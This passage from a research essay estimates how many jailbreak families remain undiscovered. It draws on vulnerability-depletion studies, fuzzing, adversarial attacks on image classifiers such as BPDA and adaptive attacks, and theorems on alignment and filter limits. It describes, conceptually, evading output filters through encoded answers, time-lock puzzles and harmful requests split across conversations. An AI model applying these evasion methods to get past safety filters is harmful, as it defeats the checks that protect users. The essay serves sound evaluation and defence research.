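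They also warn, more usefully, that the method needs a record of every encounter and fails on a curated list with one entry per bug. Every bug appears exactly once on such a list, so f<sub>1</sub>/n is 100% however thorough the search was. Iyer and colleagues' merged list of attacks has this form, as do most catalogues of jailbreaks.

Even with a proper log, the estimates depend on where the testers draw the lines between families. If a colleague decides that two of the four families seen twice were really two families each, ten families now appear once and two appear twice. The chance that the next success is new then rises from 3% to 5%, and the minimum number of unseen families rises from 4.5 to 25, even though the model and its attackers haven't changed.

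In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest counting a failure as new if the existing repairs would not stop it, a rule of thumb that also suits jailbreak families. A developer who recalculates a 95% limit every day and stops testing the first time it is low enough will often stop too early, because one of many results is bound to be low by luck. Their method avoids this problem by producing a limit that stays valid however often the developer recalculates it.

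Li and colleagues also prove that, when test inputs come from a fixed mix and the system stays the same, the chance of meeting an unseen failure never rises and eventually approaches zero. So if new jailbreak families kept arriving at a steady rate per attempt over a very long search, the attackers' methods, the model or the classification would have to be changing. The proof doesn't limit how long the rate can take to fall, and many rare families could keep it up for longer than any product is on sale.

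### A search that finds nothing

Developers would prefer to report that testers tried and failed. If each attempt succeeds with chance q, independently of the others, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)<sup>n</sup>. The largest q that is still reasonably compatible with total failure is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − q)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so q ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is about 1% after 300 failed attempts and about 0.1% after 3,000.

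A clean test offers little assurance against an attacker who makes as many attempts as the testers did. If the true rate were at the limit, that attacker would succeed at least once with probability 95%. Under Laplace's even spread, the probability is about 50%. A clean test is much better evidence about attackers with small budgets. An attacker who makes a hundredth as many attempts has at most about a 3% chance of success.

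The rule also assumes that attempts are independent, and jailbreak attempts often aren't. If 300 prompts consist of ten rewordings each of 30 ideas, and rewordings of one idea usually fail together, the testers have made closer to 30 independent attempts. The upper limit is then about 10% of ideas, rather than the 1% they might report.

Finally, such a limit holds only if future attackers draw on the same range of methods as the testers and the testers recognise every success. In early 2023 a developer could have collected 100,000 failed role-play prompts and calculated an upper limit of 0.003% on the attack success rate. That limit would not have applied to optimised suffixes, which appeared in July.

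### Ten families a year

Suppose researchers find ten new jailbreak families every year, but double the hours they spend searching each year. In the first year they spend 1,000 hours, or 100 per family. By the fifth year, finding a family takes 1,600 hours, 16 times as long, but a chart of yearly discoveries would be flat and show no sign that defences had improved.

The relationship has a simple form. After t years, total effort is 2<sup>t</sup> − 1 in units of the first year's effort, and the total number of families is 10t. Therefore

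total families = 10 × log<sub>2</sub>(1 + total effort)

If the effort spent looking for jailbreaks doubles every year and the number of new families found each year stays constant, the total found grows logarithmically with effort. Nobody has recorded the hours spent searching, so it is unknown whether jailbreaks follow this pattern. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes logarithmic growth for the failure modes of language models in general, but acknowledges that nobody has yet done the test that would show it, which is to count the modes found in increasingly large samples from one fixed deployment.

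A low count can mislead in the same way. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) examined OpenSSL, the encryption library in which researchers found the serious Heartbleed flaw in 2014. The project then became far more active, and by the end of 2016 its developers had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The earlier lack of known flaws may have meant only that few people were looking.

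Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found a similar link when they studied 292 vulnerability reports for Mozilla, 66 for the Apache web server and 21 for Tomcat. In the Mozilla data, the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Causation can run either way, since more reports also require more people to fix them. Even so, a falling count is weak evidence of a safer product unless we know how many people are working on it.

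### Do software flaws run out?

Security researchers have argued for over twenty years about whether finding and fixing flaws uses up the supply. Their main tool is the reliability growth curve, which engineers fit to the dates of past failures to predict future ones. In the simplest version, the Goel–Okumoto model, a program starts with N flaws and people find each one at the same rate b. Discoveries then slow down as the stock shrinks:

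discoveries per month = N × b × e<sup>−bt</sup>

Fitting the curve gives an estimate of N, and so of how many flaws are left. A lack of slowdown in discoveries is consistent with a supply of flaws so large that finding them barely reduces it. Some curves rise before they fall, because a new product takes time to attract attention.

Eric Rescorla applied these curves to security in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004). He used 1,391 vulnerabilities from a US government database, keeping only those whose date of first appearance in a product he could estimate. He then looked closely at one version each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux, which had between 39 and 111 flaws each. None showed a statistically significant decline in discoveries. When he grouped flaws by the year they entered the software, only those from 1999 showed a clear decline.

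Rescorla concluded that he could not rule out a constant rate of discovery, which is weaker than finding one. The rate sloped downward in three of his four programs, but with so few flaws a slow decline would be hard to tell from chance. He also fitted the exponential curve to all the records pooled together, knowing that pooling would exaggerate any decline. The curve implied an original total of 1,521 flaws, with only 130 left to find. The same database was therefore compatible with both a nearly exhausted supply of flaws and an endless one.

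Two years later, Ozment and Schechter tried again in *Milk or Wine* (2006), with better dates and a more promising subject. They studied OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long put security first, and used its archived source code to determine when each flaw had been introduced. They counted 140 vulnerabilities found over seven and a half years, of which 87 were already present in the first version they studied.

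Reports of those older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The researchers also divided the period into eighths, but the numbers were then too small to show the shape of the decline. They tried seven growth models, and one predicted the data acceptably. By its estimate, the expected time between discoveries grew from about 20 days to about 42, and 67.6% of the older flaws had already been found. The percentage is less reliable than the slowdown because the model, which John Musa developed, normally has a logarithmic curve that never levels off and so implies no final total.

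This supports the idea that repair helps, but the pace was slow. Half of the older flaws that were found took at least 2.6 years to find, even though the people running the project were looking for them. In a note added to his earlier paper, *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment says that the larger dataset showed depletion starting later and running more slowly than he had first predicted.

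Ozment and Schechter couldn't adjust for effort, because vulnerability reports don't record how many people searched or how skilled they were. Part of the decline might therefore reflect waning interest in old code. A longer study reduces this concern but doesn't remove it. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure with age, but newer code was not necessarily safer than older code.

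Ozment and Schechter needed 87 flaws in a single, stable body of code to detect a halving of the discovery rate. The 34 published jailbreak attacks that Xu and colleagues surveyed, spread over many models, could not show a change of that size.

### Machines that count their own attempts

Fuzzing gives a cleaner test of the formulas because it records effort exactly. A fuzzer is a program that feeds another program vast numbers of partly random inputs and checks for crashes. Böhme compared this to a biologist collecting insects in a rainforest. Each input is a specimen, and the path it takes through the program's code is its species.

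In his main example, Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours that chance was about 8 in ten million. The fuzzer found no crashes in almost a billion inputs.

The example also shows why the time since the last discovery is a poor guide to how close a search is to finished. At 12 hours, AFL had gone 18 minutes without finding a new path, but the search was still productive. At 24 hours, it had found a new path just 31 seconds earlier, even though the search was nearly over. Several months without a new jailbreak family could likewise be mistaken for a sign that few remain to be found.

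Chao's formula did less well early on. It should give a minimum, but applied to the 12-hour counts it gives about 6,370 paths in total. By the end of the week, AFL had found 5,392 paths and Böhme's estimate of the total was 5,408, almost a thousand lower than Chao's supposed minimum. The likely reason is that AFL keeps inputs that reached new paths and makes variations on them, so its chance of reaching each path changes as it runs, while the formulas assume that these chances are fixed.

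Learning can also produce jumps in discovery. Ten minutes into the run, AFL had executed 70.5% of the program's statements, and the extrapolation predicted that it would reach 71.7% after five more minutes. It reached 83.3%, which Böhme attributes to the adaptive search. From the first hour onwards, all of his published forecasts for this program were within one percentage point. The method worked once the fuzzer had done most of its learning, and jailbreak researchers show no sign of having reached that stage.

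Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, measured how discovery grows with effort, using almost 300 open-source programs, two fuzzers and more than four years of processor time. Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new discoveries in a fixed time, so finding linearly more flaws in that time required exponentially more machines. For flaws already known, twice as many machines found them in half the time. Böhme and Falk simulated the extra machines by dividing the times in ordinary runs by the number of machines, which assumes that machines share everything they learn without overhead.

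They thought this assumption favored the searcher, but *UltraFuzz* (2020) reports that a well-coordinated group of real fuzzers achieved a more than proportional speed-up, and suggests that the law may not hold. Coordination could matter even more among people, who can explain ideas to each other as well as share inputs that worked.

If something like Böhme and Falk's law holds for jailbreaks, more computing power will mostly help attackers repeat and vary known techniques, while finding new families at a steady yearly rate will take rapidly increasing effort. That would be consistent with the many recombinations of known techniques in the public record. But the law describes one searcher using one method, and new families usually come from someone trying a different method.

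### Where jailbreaks break the assumptions

Patching changes what the 3% in the earlier example means. Suppose the testers' 200 successes came from 2,000 attempts. About 3% of that 10%, or one attempt in 333, would then have succeeded through a new family. If the developer patches all 40 known families perfectly, every later success will come from a new family, so the useful measure is the overall success rate. One in 333 is a fair first guess if attackers carry on exactly as before, but those who relied on the patched families will start exploring, and the rate at which they find new ones depends on skills that the original log didn't measure.

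Patching also makes these estimates unreliable, because they depend on seeing the same family more than once. Shape of Code (2023), a blog on evidence in software engineering, points out that recent fuzzing studies leave faults in place, so the fuzzer can meet the same mistake many times, whereas earlier researchers fixed faults as they found them. If a developer blocks each jailbreak family after its first success, every family will appear in the log exactly once, and the formula will return 100%. To use the formula, testers would have to attack a copy of the system that stays unpatched until the count is finished.

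Discoveries also come in clusters. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (2021) found that many heavily tested projects had long periods of slow discovery broken by bursts. Rescorla's data included a month in which 9 of the 51 new vulnerabilities came from a single program. He also worried that once someone discovers a new class of flaw, others quickly find the easy examples everywhere. Jailbreak research probably works this way, since a published attack draws imitators. A burst of successes from one new idea then looks like many independent finds, and a quiet spell may only mean that nobody has had the next idea yet.

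Biologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by netting two samples and counting how many fish appear in both. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that this method fails for fuzzing, because it is often unclear whether two crashes come from the same flaw and because the samples are not independent. Both problems are worse for jailbreaks, because people disagree about which attacks belong to the same family, and they read each other's work. Böhme's results suggest that dependence between samples need not invalidate the estimate in a long automated run on one target, but they don't resolve the disagreement about families.

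The system being attacked also changes. Of the 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, 53 were introduced after the study began, some by features meant to improve security. The next version had by far the most reported flaws per line of new code, and five of its 14 were in newly added encryption software. Security code may attract more scrutiny, so it isn't necessarily worse than other code, but any new safeguard can itself be attacked, including a new classifier added to a language model.

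Replacing a model is a bigger change than updating an operating system. At least 61% of OpenBSD's code survived unaltered for seven and a half years, which is why counts of past flaws could help estimate how many remained. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many of one model's weaknesses its successor inherits. If it inherits most of them, earlier counts can still be used. Otherwise, the estimate of undiscovered jailbreak families has to start again at each release, with few observations and a wide margin of error.

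Automated search changes how jailbreaks are sampled in ways that can't be predicted from past counts. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) models the discovery of software flaws with separate settings for how productive a searcher is and how slowly its discovery rate declines. The paper treats the second setting as a measure of creativity. In the model, simple fuzzers stop finding new flaws after a few months, while an AI system that is as creative as people but ten times faster is still finding them ten years later. These results are calculated from assumed settings, not observed, but the distinction between productivity and creativity is useful for jailbreaks. A faster searcher with the same ideas will run through the known combinations sooner, so its discovery rate will rise sharply and then fall. If automated systems also become more creative, families too rare to appear in a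 log of 200 human successes could become common within one product's lifetime, and the 3% figure would not have reflected that risk.

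## Adversarial examples in image classifiers: attacks, defences and proofs

Mistakes in image recognition are a closer comparison for jailbreaks than software flaws are. Researchers have been attacking and defending image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" to a picture, since 2013. This is one of the longer records in machine learning, though attacks on spam filters go back further. For most of that time, attackers and defenders have worked on a problem defined precisely enough to score their results.

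A classifier reads a picture as a list of numbers x, one for each colour value of each pixel. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, give the usual definition of the attacker's task. For a picture x of class c and a limit ε, find an altered picture x′ such that

distance(x, x′) ≤ ε and label(x′) ≠ c

The most common measure of distance between an original image and its altered version is the largest change to any single colour value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, the usual limit is 8/255. The attacker may raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, a change people often fail to notice.

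An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel affects the classifier's error. The attacker then nudges every pixel in the direction that increases the error, trims any change larger than a set limit, ε, and repeats, often for hundreds or thousands of steps. This works extremely well on ordinary classifiers. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, an undefended model labels 94.78% of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly before the attack and none of them afterwards.

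A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. This figure is only as reliable as the attack used to measure it, because a better attack can lower it and only a better defence can raise it.

### Defences tested against the wrong attack

The earliest defence, adversarial training, adds adversarial examples to the training data with their correct labels. Its first version stopped the one-step attack used to generate the examples, but researchers soon showed that attacks with several steps still worked. Attackers also quickly broke most of the later defences that Shafahi and colleagues list. The list includes special activation functions, programs that clean up a picture before classification, and detectors for altered pictures.

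Combining defences did not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) tested groups of detectors against attacks designed for the whole group, and found that the groups were not significantly harder to beat than their individual members. This is a warning for developers of language models, who also rely on several imperfect layers of defence.

Two audits then examined published defences systematically. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) studied nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model, and none came with a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The adversarial examples still existed, but the attacker had no useful gradient for finding them.

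If a defence rounds every colour value before classification, a tiny change to a pixel usually disappears, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. Athalye and colleagues bypassed such defences with a technique they called Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA). They ran the picture through the real system, then calculated the gradient as if rounding had left its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but good enough over many steps. For defences that altered pictures at random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

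They broke six of the seven defences completely, leaving robust accuracies between 0% and 9% when each defence was used alone. The seventh, which protected a handwritten-digit classifier, kept 55% robust accuracy. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients were both forms of adversarial training.

The audit also listed warning signs for defenders. For example, an attack that takes many steps should do better than one that takes a single step, and an attacker allowed unlimited changes to the image should always succeed. If either test fails, the attack is probably getting stuck, which would make the defence look more robust than it is.

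Researchers took much of this advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no defences were tested with adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third were in 2018 and nearly all were by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and circumvented every one. The designers of twelve accepted the results, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

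Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the fact that all thirteen failed doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. But they reported every defence they selected, and almost all the designers had already tried their own adaptive attacks. Many had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. Small changes to a picture then make the output jump, which makes the gradient unreliable. On RobustBench, one model with this defence has a robust accuracy of 18.5% under the leaderboard's standard attacks and 7.4% under a more persistent attack that relies mostly on trial and error. An attack that Tramèr and colleagues tailored to the defence reduced a different model's robust accuracy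 to 0.16%.

Athalye and colleagues had to develop new techniques for their audit, whereas Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences by adapting well-known tools to each target, without discovering a new attack family. A long run of broken defences may therefore reflect designers' poor testing more than attackers' inventiveness. The same could be true of patched chatbots, and a later audit of twelve language-model defences had similar results.

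### The defence that held

Adversarial training survived in the version that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues presented in 2018. It treats training as a contest between the model and an attacker:

choose weights θ to minimise the average of [ max L(f<sub>θ</sub>(x + δ), y) over all changes δ within ε ]

Here f<sub>θ</sub> is the classifier, y is the correct label and L measures the error. Each training step uses a many-step attack to search for the change δ that increases the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the changed image.

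Athalye and colleagues measured a robust accuracy of 47% for this model on CIFAR-10. The RobustBench figure in April 2026 was 44.04%. The model is one of the best-known targets in the field, yet its score fell only about three points over eight years of better attacks, and part of that drop comes from a slightly larger ε. A defence can therefore be stable even when it is so weak that the model fails on more than half of the images.

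Later models improved on it. The table shows selected records from RobustBench, which scores models with AutoAttack, a standard suite of four attacks. RobustBench lowers a model's score if anyone reports a stronger attack on it.

| Published | Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Approach |
|---|---|---|
| – | 0% | No defence |
| 2018 | 44.04% | Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues |
| Mid-2019 | 53.08% | A training objective that balances ordinary and robust accuracy |
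| Late 2019 | 59.53% | Additional unlabelled pictures |
| October 2020 | 65.87% | A larger network and additional data |
| 2023 | 70.69% | 50 million synthetic pictures |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million synthetic pictures and a larger network |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first two and a half years and by 8 points in the almost four years after that. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the 2024 model first. Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets such as CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and a RobustBench record of 42.66%.

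Defended models also tend to be less accurate on unaltered pictures. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) tested 98 defended CIFAR-10 models and found that they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on such pictures than undefended models with the same or a similar design, and 12 points less accurate than the best undefended model. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a safeguard that blocks harmless requests.

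Bunzel gives the record as 75.28%, the AutoAttack score of a model that uses MeanSparse, a 2024 defence. RobustBench ranks that model second, because an adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%. MeanSparse is a component that can be added to a trained model, and the same model without it holds the record at 73.71%. Under the adaptive attack, the component made the model slightly worse, although it had appeared to add about 1.5 percentage points under AutoAttack. A second MeanSparse model fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, also below the score of the model it was built on. Both attacks used BPDA, a technique that Athalye and colleagues had published six years before the defence.

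AutoAttack was not meant to settle such cases. The *RobustBench* paper invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks so that designers do not tune their defences to AutoAttack.

### Why the last quarter is so hard

The 2024 record comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who also asked how far the same methods could go. They trained models of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a curve to the results. For synthetic pictures of perfect quality, the curve has the form

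L = A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup> + E

where N is the number of weights in the model, D is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. A larger model shrinks the first term and more data shrinks the second, but nothing shrinks E. Converted into accuracy, this floor on the error puts a ceiling on robustness at about 90%.

Reaching it would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips available at the time. The record model had needed a little over 10<sup>21</sup>. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong, and a better training method would change the curve. Still, the estimate suggests that developers probably can't solve the problem by scaling up their current methods.

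Bartoldson and colleagues also showed people some of the pictures that had fooled their model. They estimate that in about 10% of attacked pictures the original label no longer fits, so a person would fail too. For example, an attack can change a picture of a blurry horse until it no longer looks like a horse, but the benchmark still counts only "horse" as correct. The study was small, but it suggests that the record model is about 16 points short of human performance and that the remaining 10 points come from a fault in the test, not a security weakness in the model.

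A certified defence comes with a proof that no change within ε can alter the model's label for a particular picture. RobustBench includes a certified model for CIFAR-10, with proofs for 32.24% of the test pictures. The model labels 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so a perfect attack could lower that score by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The proofs rule out undiscovered attacks on the certified pictures, but only attacks that make one kind of change up to one size. They don't cover an attacker who makes a slightly larger change or rotates the picture. The model also labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Certified defences show that a designer can rule out every attack in a well-defined set, but refuting the claim that every deployed model has some successful attack would take a proof covering every possible input.

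### Proofs that attacks must exist

Other mathematical results favour the attacker. They are useful here because, as the calculation with Laplace's formula showed, the patch record alone can't establish that a model will always be breakable. Each result depends on its assumptions, and most don't include an estimate of how long an attacker would have to search.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem simple enough to analyse completely. Each point lies on one of two concentric spheres in n-dimensional space, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must identify which. The main experiments used n = 500.

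On a sphere with that many dimensions, nearly all of the surface lies close to any given equator. Even if a model's errors are packed into one small cap around a pole, a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator, so most points are close to it. Gilmer and colleagues prove that no other arrangement of the errors can keep them further away on average. For a model with error rate μ, the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

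Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − μ)/√n

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the formula gives 0.10, whereas two random points on the sphere are typically about 1.4 apart. To double the distance to 0.21, the designer would have to reduce the error rate from one in a hundred to about one in 600,000.

One network in "Adversarial Spheres" made no mistakes on 20 million random points. By the rule of three, this puts its error rate below about one in 7 million, with 95% confidence. A gradient attack still found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Even millions of random tests can miss failures that a directed search finds easily.

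But the theorem applies only to models that make some errors. With enough training data, a simpler network separated the two spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. The theorem also doesn't establish how much computation it takes to find an error. Gilmer and colleagues point out that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Their own attack was fast, but they showed this only by experiment on particular networks.

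Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to pictures, treated as points in a cube with one dimension for each colour value. Take a class to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within ordinary straight-line distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U × e<sup>−2πε²</sup>/(2πε)

The guarantee depends on U, the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. If the pictures were spread evenly over the cube, U would be 1, and more than 99.9% of them would be vulnerable at ε = 1. But real pictures occupy a tiny part of the cube. If those in one class used only half of the brightness range in each of the 3,072 values that make up a CIFAR-10 picture, U would be at least 2<sup>3072</sup>, or about 10<sup>925</sup>. Even at ε = 10, a size that Shafahi and colleagues use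 for larger pictures, the guarantee disappears once U passes about 10<sup>275</sup>.

The same formula covers the distance used on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but at the leaderboard's ε of about 0.03 it guarantees nothing, even when U is 1. A tighter version gives a useful guarantee only for classes to which the classifier assigns a small part of the cube. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions, and they describe a class of pictures for which extra dimensions do not reduce robustness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the related result for spheres a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness is impossible for real images.

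### A theorem that limits the attacker's effort

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned to language models and obtained a more informative result. They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = α × P<sub>bad</sub> + (1 − α) × P<sub>good</sub>

Safety training makes α, the initial weight of the badly behaved source, very small. An attacker can raise it by writing a prompt that sounds like the bad source. Every such sentence is evidence about which source is speaking, and on average it multiplies the odds in favour of the bad one by at least e<sup>β</sup>, where β measures how different the two sources are. The bad source therefore takes over after roughly ln(1/α)/β sentences. The exact theorem guarantees that some prompt of length

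(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/η) + ln 4)

brings the model's behaviour to within η of the bad source's.

In experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With η at 0.01, those ranges imply prompts of two to eight sentences. Under the same formula, safety training that makes bad behaviour rarer lengthens the required prompt only slightly. Reducing α by a factor of a thousand would add about a third of a sentence at β = 20 and less than one and a half sentences at β = 5.

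This theorem does bear on how much effort an attack takes, because it puts an upper limit on the length of the prompt needed and its proof shows how to construct one. The attacker samples sentences from the bad source. Wolf and colleagues imitated that source by training a copy of the model to behave badly, and about three sentences from the copy were enough to overturn the behaviour of a safety-trained Llama 2 model.

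The theorem has limited implications for commercial chatbots. It assumes that the bad source stays bad whatever the prompt says and remains distinguishable from the good one as the conversation grows. The experiments tested attitudes such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and a model that adopts a bad attitude does not necessarily give correct instructions for a weapon. The theorem also describes a model on its own, without an input classifier. Input classifiers are good at catching prompts made of several openly bad sentences, so how hard it is to get such a prompt past a complete system remains an open question.

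### Limits on filters

There are also impossibility results for filters. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) begin *LLM Censorship* with Rice's theorem, the result that no general procedure can decide from a program's text what the program will do. A filter therefore can't reliably recognise every harmful program. The theorem strictly applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as they acknowledge, and antivirus software is useful despite it.

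Their second argument applies to answers of limited length. Suppose the user tells the model to encode its answer, and the filter receives only the encoded text. Any harmless-looking text could be the encoded form of a harmful answer, so a filter that must block every disguised harmful answer has to block everything. The proof allows any reversible code, including codes whose key contains the harmful information, so that the user learns nothing from the model. It also assumes that the filter has no access to the code. Anthropic's exchange classifier, a response to disguised answers of this kind, scores the answer together with the prompt, so its input is more likely to include the encoding instructions.

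Glukhov and colleagues describe a further attack that no filter on single answers can stop. The user asks for harmless pieces of a harmful answer in separate conversations, then assembles them. The user has to know how the pieces fit together, so the attack is most useful to people who already know enough to need little help. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, with access controls and monitoring of users.

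*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) uses cryptography to prove a stronger limit. Its construction relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. The attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and hides the puzzle in the word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough computing time to recover the request and answer it. A much faster filter can't solve the puzzle, and without the solution it can't distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

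This theorem does limit the attacker's effort, since producing the harmful prompt takes about as long as producing an innocent one. But it proves only that some language model has this weakness, and the model in the proof is built to look for puzzles and obey them. Ball and colleagues call its behaviour contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often foreshadowed real ones. That is a fair reason for caution, but not evidence about how hard it is to attack an existing chatbot. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that have as much computing time as the model or access to its internal workings.

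*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that no guardrail can enforce a policy against every adversarial prompt. If that is right, some prompt can defeat any given guardrail, but the result doesn't show how hard that prompt is to find.

### How far the image record carries over

Rando, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that defenders are worse off with language models than they were with image classifiers. Everyone can agree whether a classifier has called a cat a dog, but "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an output is harmful, and that model can be wrong or be fooled. A defence that filtered outputs with the same model would automatically get a perfect score.

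The attacker's options are also unlimited, because a jailbreak can be any text, whereas an image attack has to stay within ε of a given picture. Without an ε, designers have no obvious set of inputs over which to prove robustness, and adversarial training has no well-defined worst case to search for. Owners of commercial models change them without notice, so researchers cannot repeat each other's tests. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work may bring little progress, given that researchers have not solved even the simple version of the problem.

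They point out that text comes in separate words, so an attacker can't adjust a prompt by tiny amounts as with a pixel, and gradient search is much less effective. When they wrote, people still found better jailbreaks than programs did. They rightly count this as a difficulty for anyone who wants to train or test a defence against the strongest attacks. It also helps the defender because attacks take more effort, although AI systems have since begun to design better search programs.

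Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views in an appendix. One is that a chatbot's rule may be easier to enforce, because it should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier must recognise a cat in some pictures and a dog in others. Another is that newer models seem harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of typical attacks but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. Their distinction is sound, but their "worst" attacks include any that work, however much effort they take, so it concerns whether an attack exists more than how hard it is to carry out.

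The image benchmarks are also unusually favourable to the attacker, who has the model's weights, unlimited attempts and a fixed target that must label every picture. An attack succeeds if it causes one wrong label on one picture, and the attacker can compute a new alteration for the next. By contrast, a company that hosts a language model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns, ban accounts and update its safeguards. Its most serious attackers need a universal jailbreak that gets correct answers to many questions.

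Image researchers have tested only some of these advantages. A detector that rejects suspicious pictures is a form of refusal, but attackers who knew how the detectors worked defeated them, both individually and in combination, so the ability to refuse is not enough by itself. Hiding the weights may also protect a model less than it seems to, since *Adversarial Example Defenses* found that pictures designed to beat one defence often beat others too. The benchmarks never included bans, limits on attempts or repairs made during an attack, so ten years of broken image defences are poor evidence about a system that relies on those measures.

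The lessons from audits of image-classifier defences apply to jailbreaks better than the robustness scores do. Competent designers, writing for reviewers at leading conferences, repeatedly believed they had tested a defence properly until an outsider used familiar tools to show that they had not. Because that mistake is not specific to images, robustness estimates should give little weight to a developer's report that nobody has broken its safeguards until skilled outsiders have had time to adapt their attacks to them.

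## Experiments on model scale, attacker skill and repeated attempts

Since 2022, language models have grown larger, developers have put more work into safety training, and attackers have gained experience and AI assistants. Any of these changes could alter the number of new jailbreak families per year. A timeline can't separate their effects because the changes happened together, but researchers can do so in experiments by varying one at a time.

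### Model size and adversarial training

Larger models might be harder to fool simply because they understand more. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) tested this on two families of open models. The ten Pythia models learned from the same collection of text and have between 14 million and 12 billion weights. The models tested from Qwen2.5, a more modern family, have between 0.5 and 14 billion weights.

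The researchers turned most of the models into classifiers for six tasks with two possible answers, such as spotting spam, deciding whether a film review is positive, and checking whether two passwords match. On these tasks, an attack succeeds if it turns a correct answer into a wrong one, so nobody has to judge what counts as harmful. A seventh task tested whether Qwen chat models refuse harmful requests. All three attacks add a string to the end of the text. One picks the string at random, another uses the suffix search by Zou and colleagues, and the third, BEAST, builds the string one token at a time from the most promising candidates.

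Without adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the suffix search fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million, and on a task that compares the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference. Larger Qwen chat models refused more reliably, but they had already had safety training, which the team thinks explains the trend.

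Adversarial training had a much clearer effect. In each round the team attacked the current model, added 200 new attacked examples to a pool, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but used more computation in total, because each round required more. If they were more robust at the start, training preserved that advantage but did not increase it.

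The most useful results for forecasting concern attacks that the training left out. Models trained against the suffix search also resisted BEAST, which is a weaker attack. When the team moved the attack string from the end of a spam message to a point 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their robustness and smaller ones kept less. When the string went at the beginning, no model reliably kept it. (The team ran that last test only once per model because it was expensive.)

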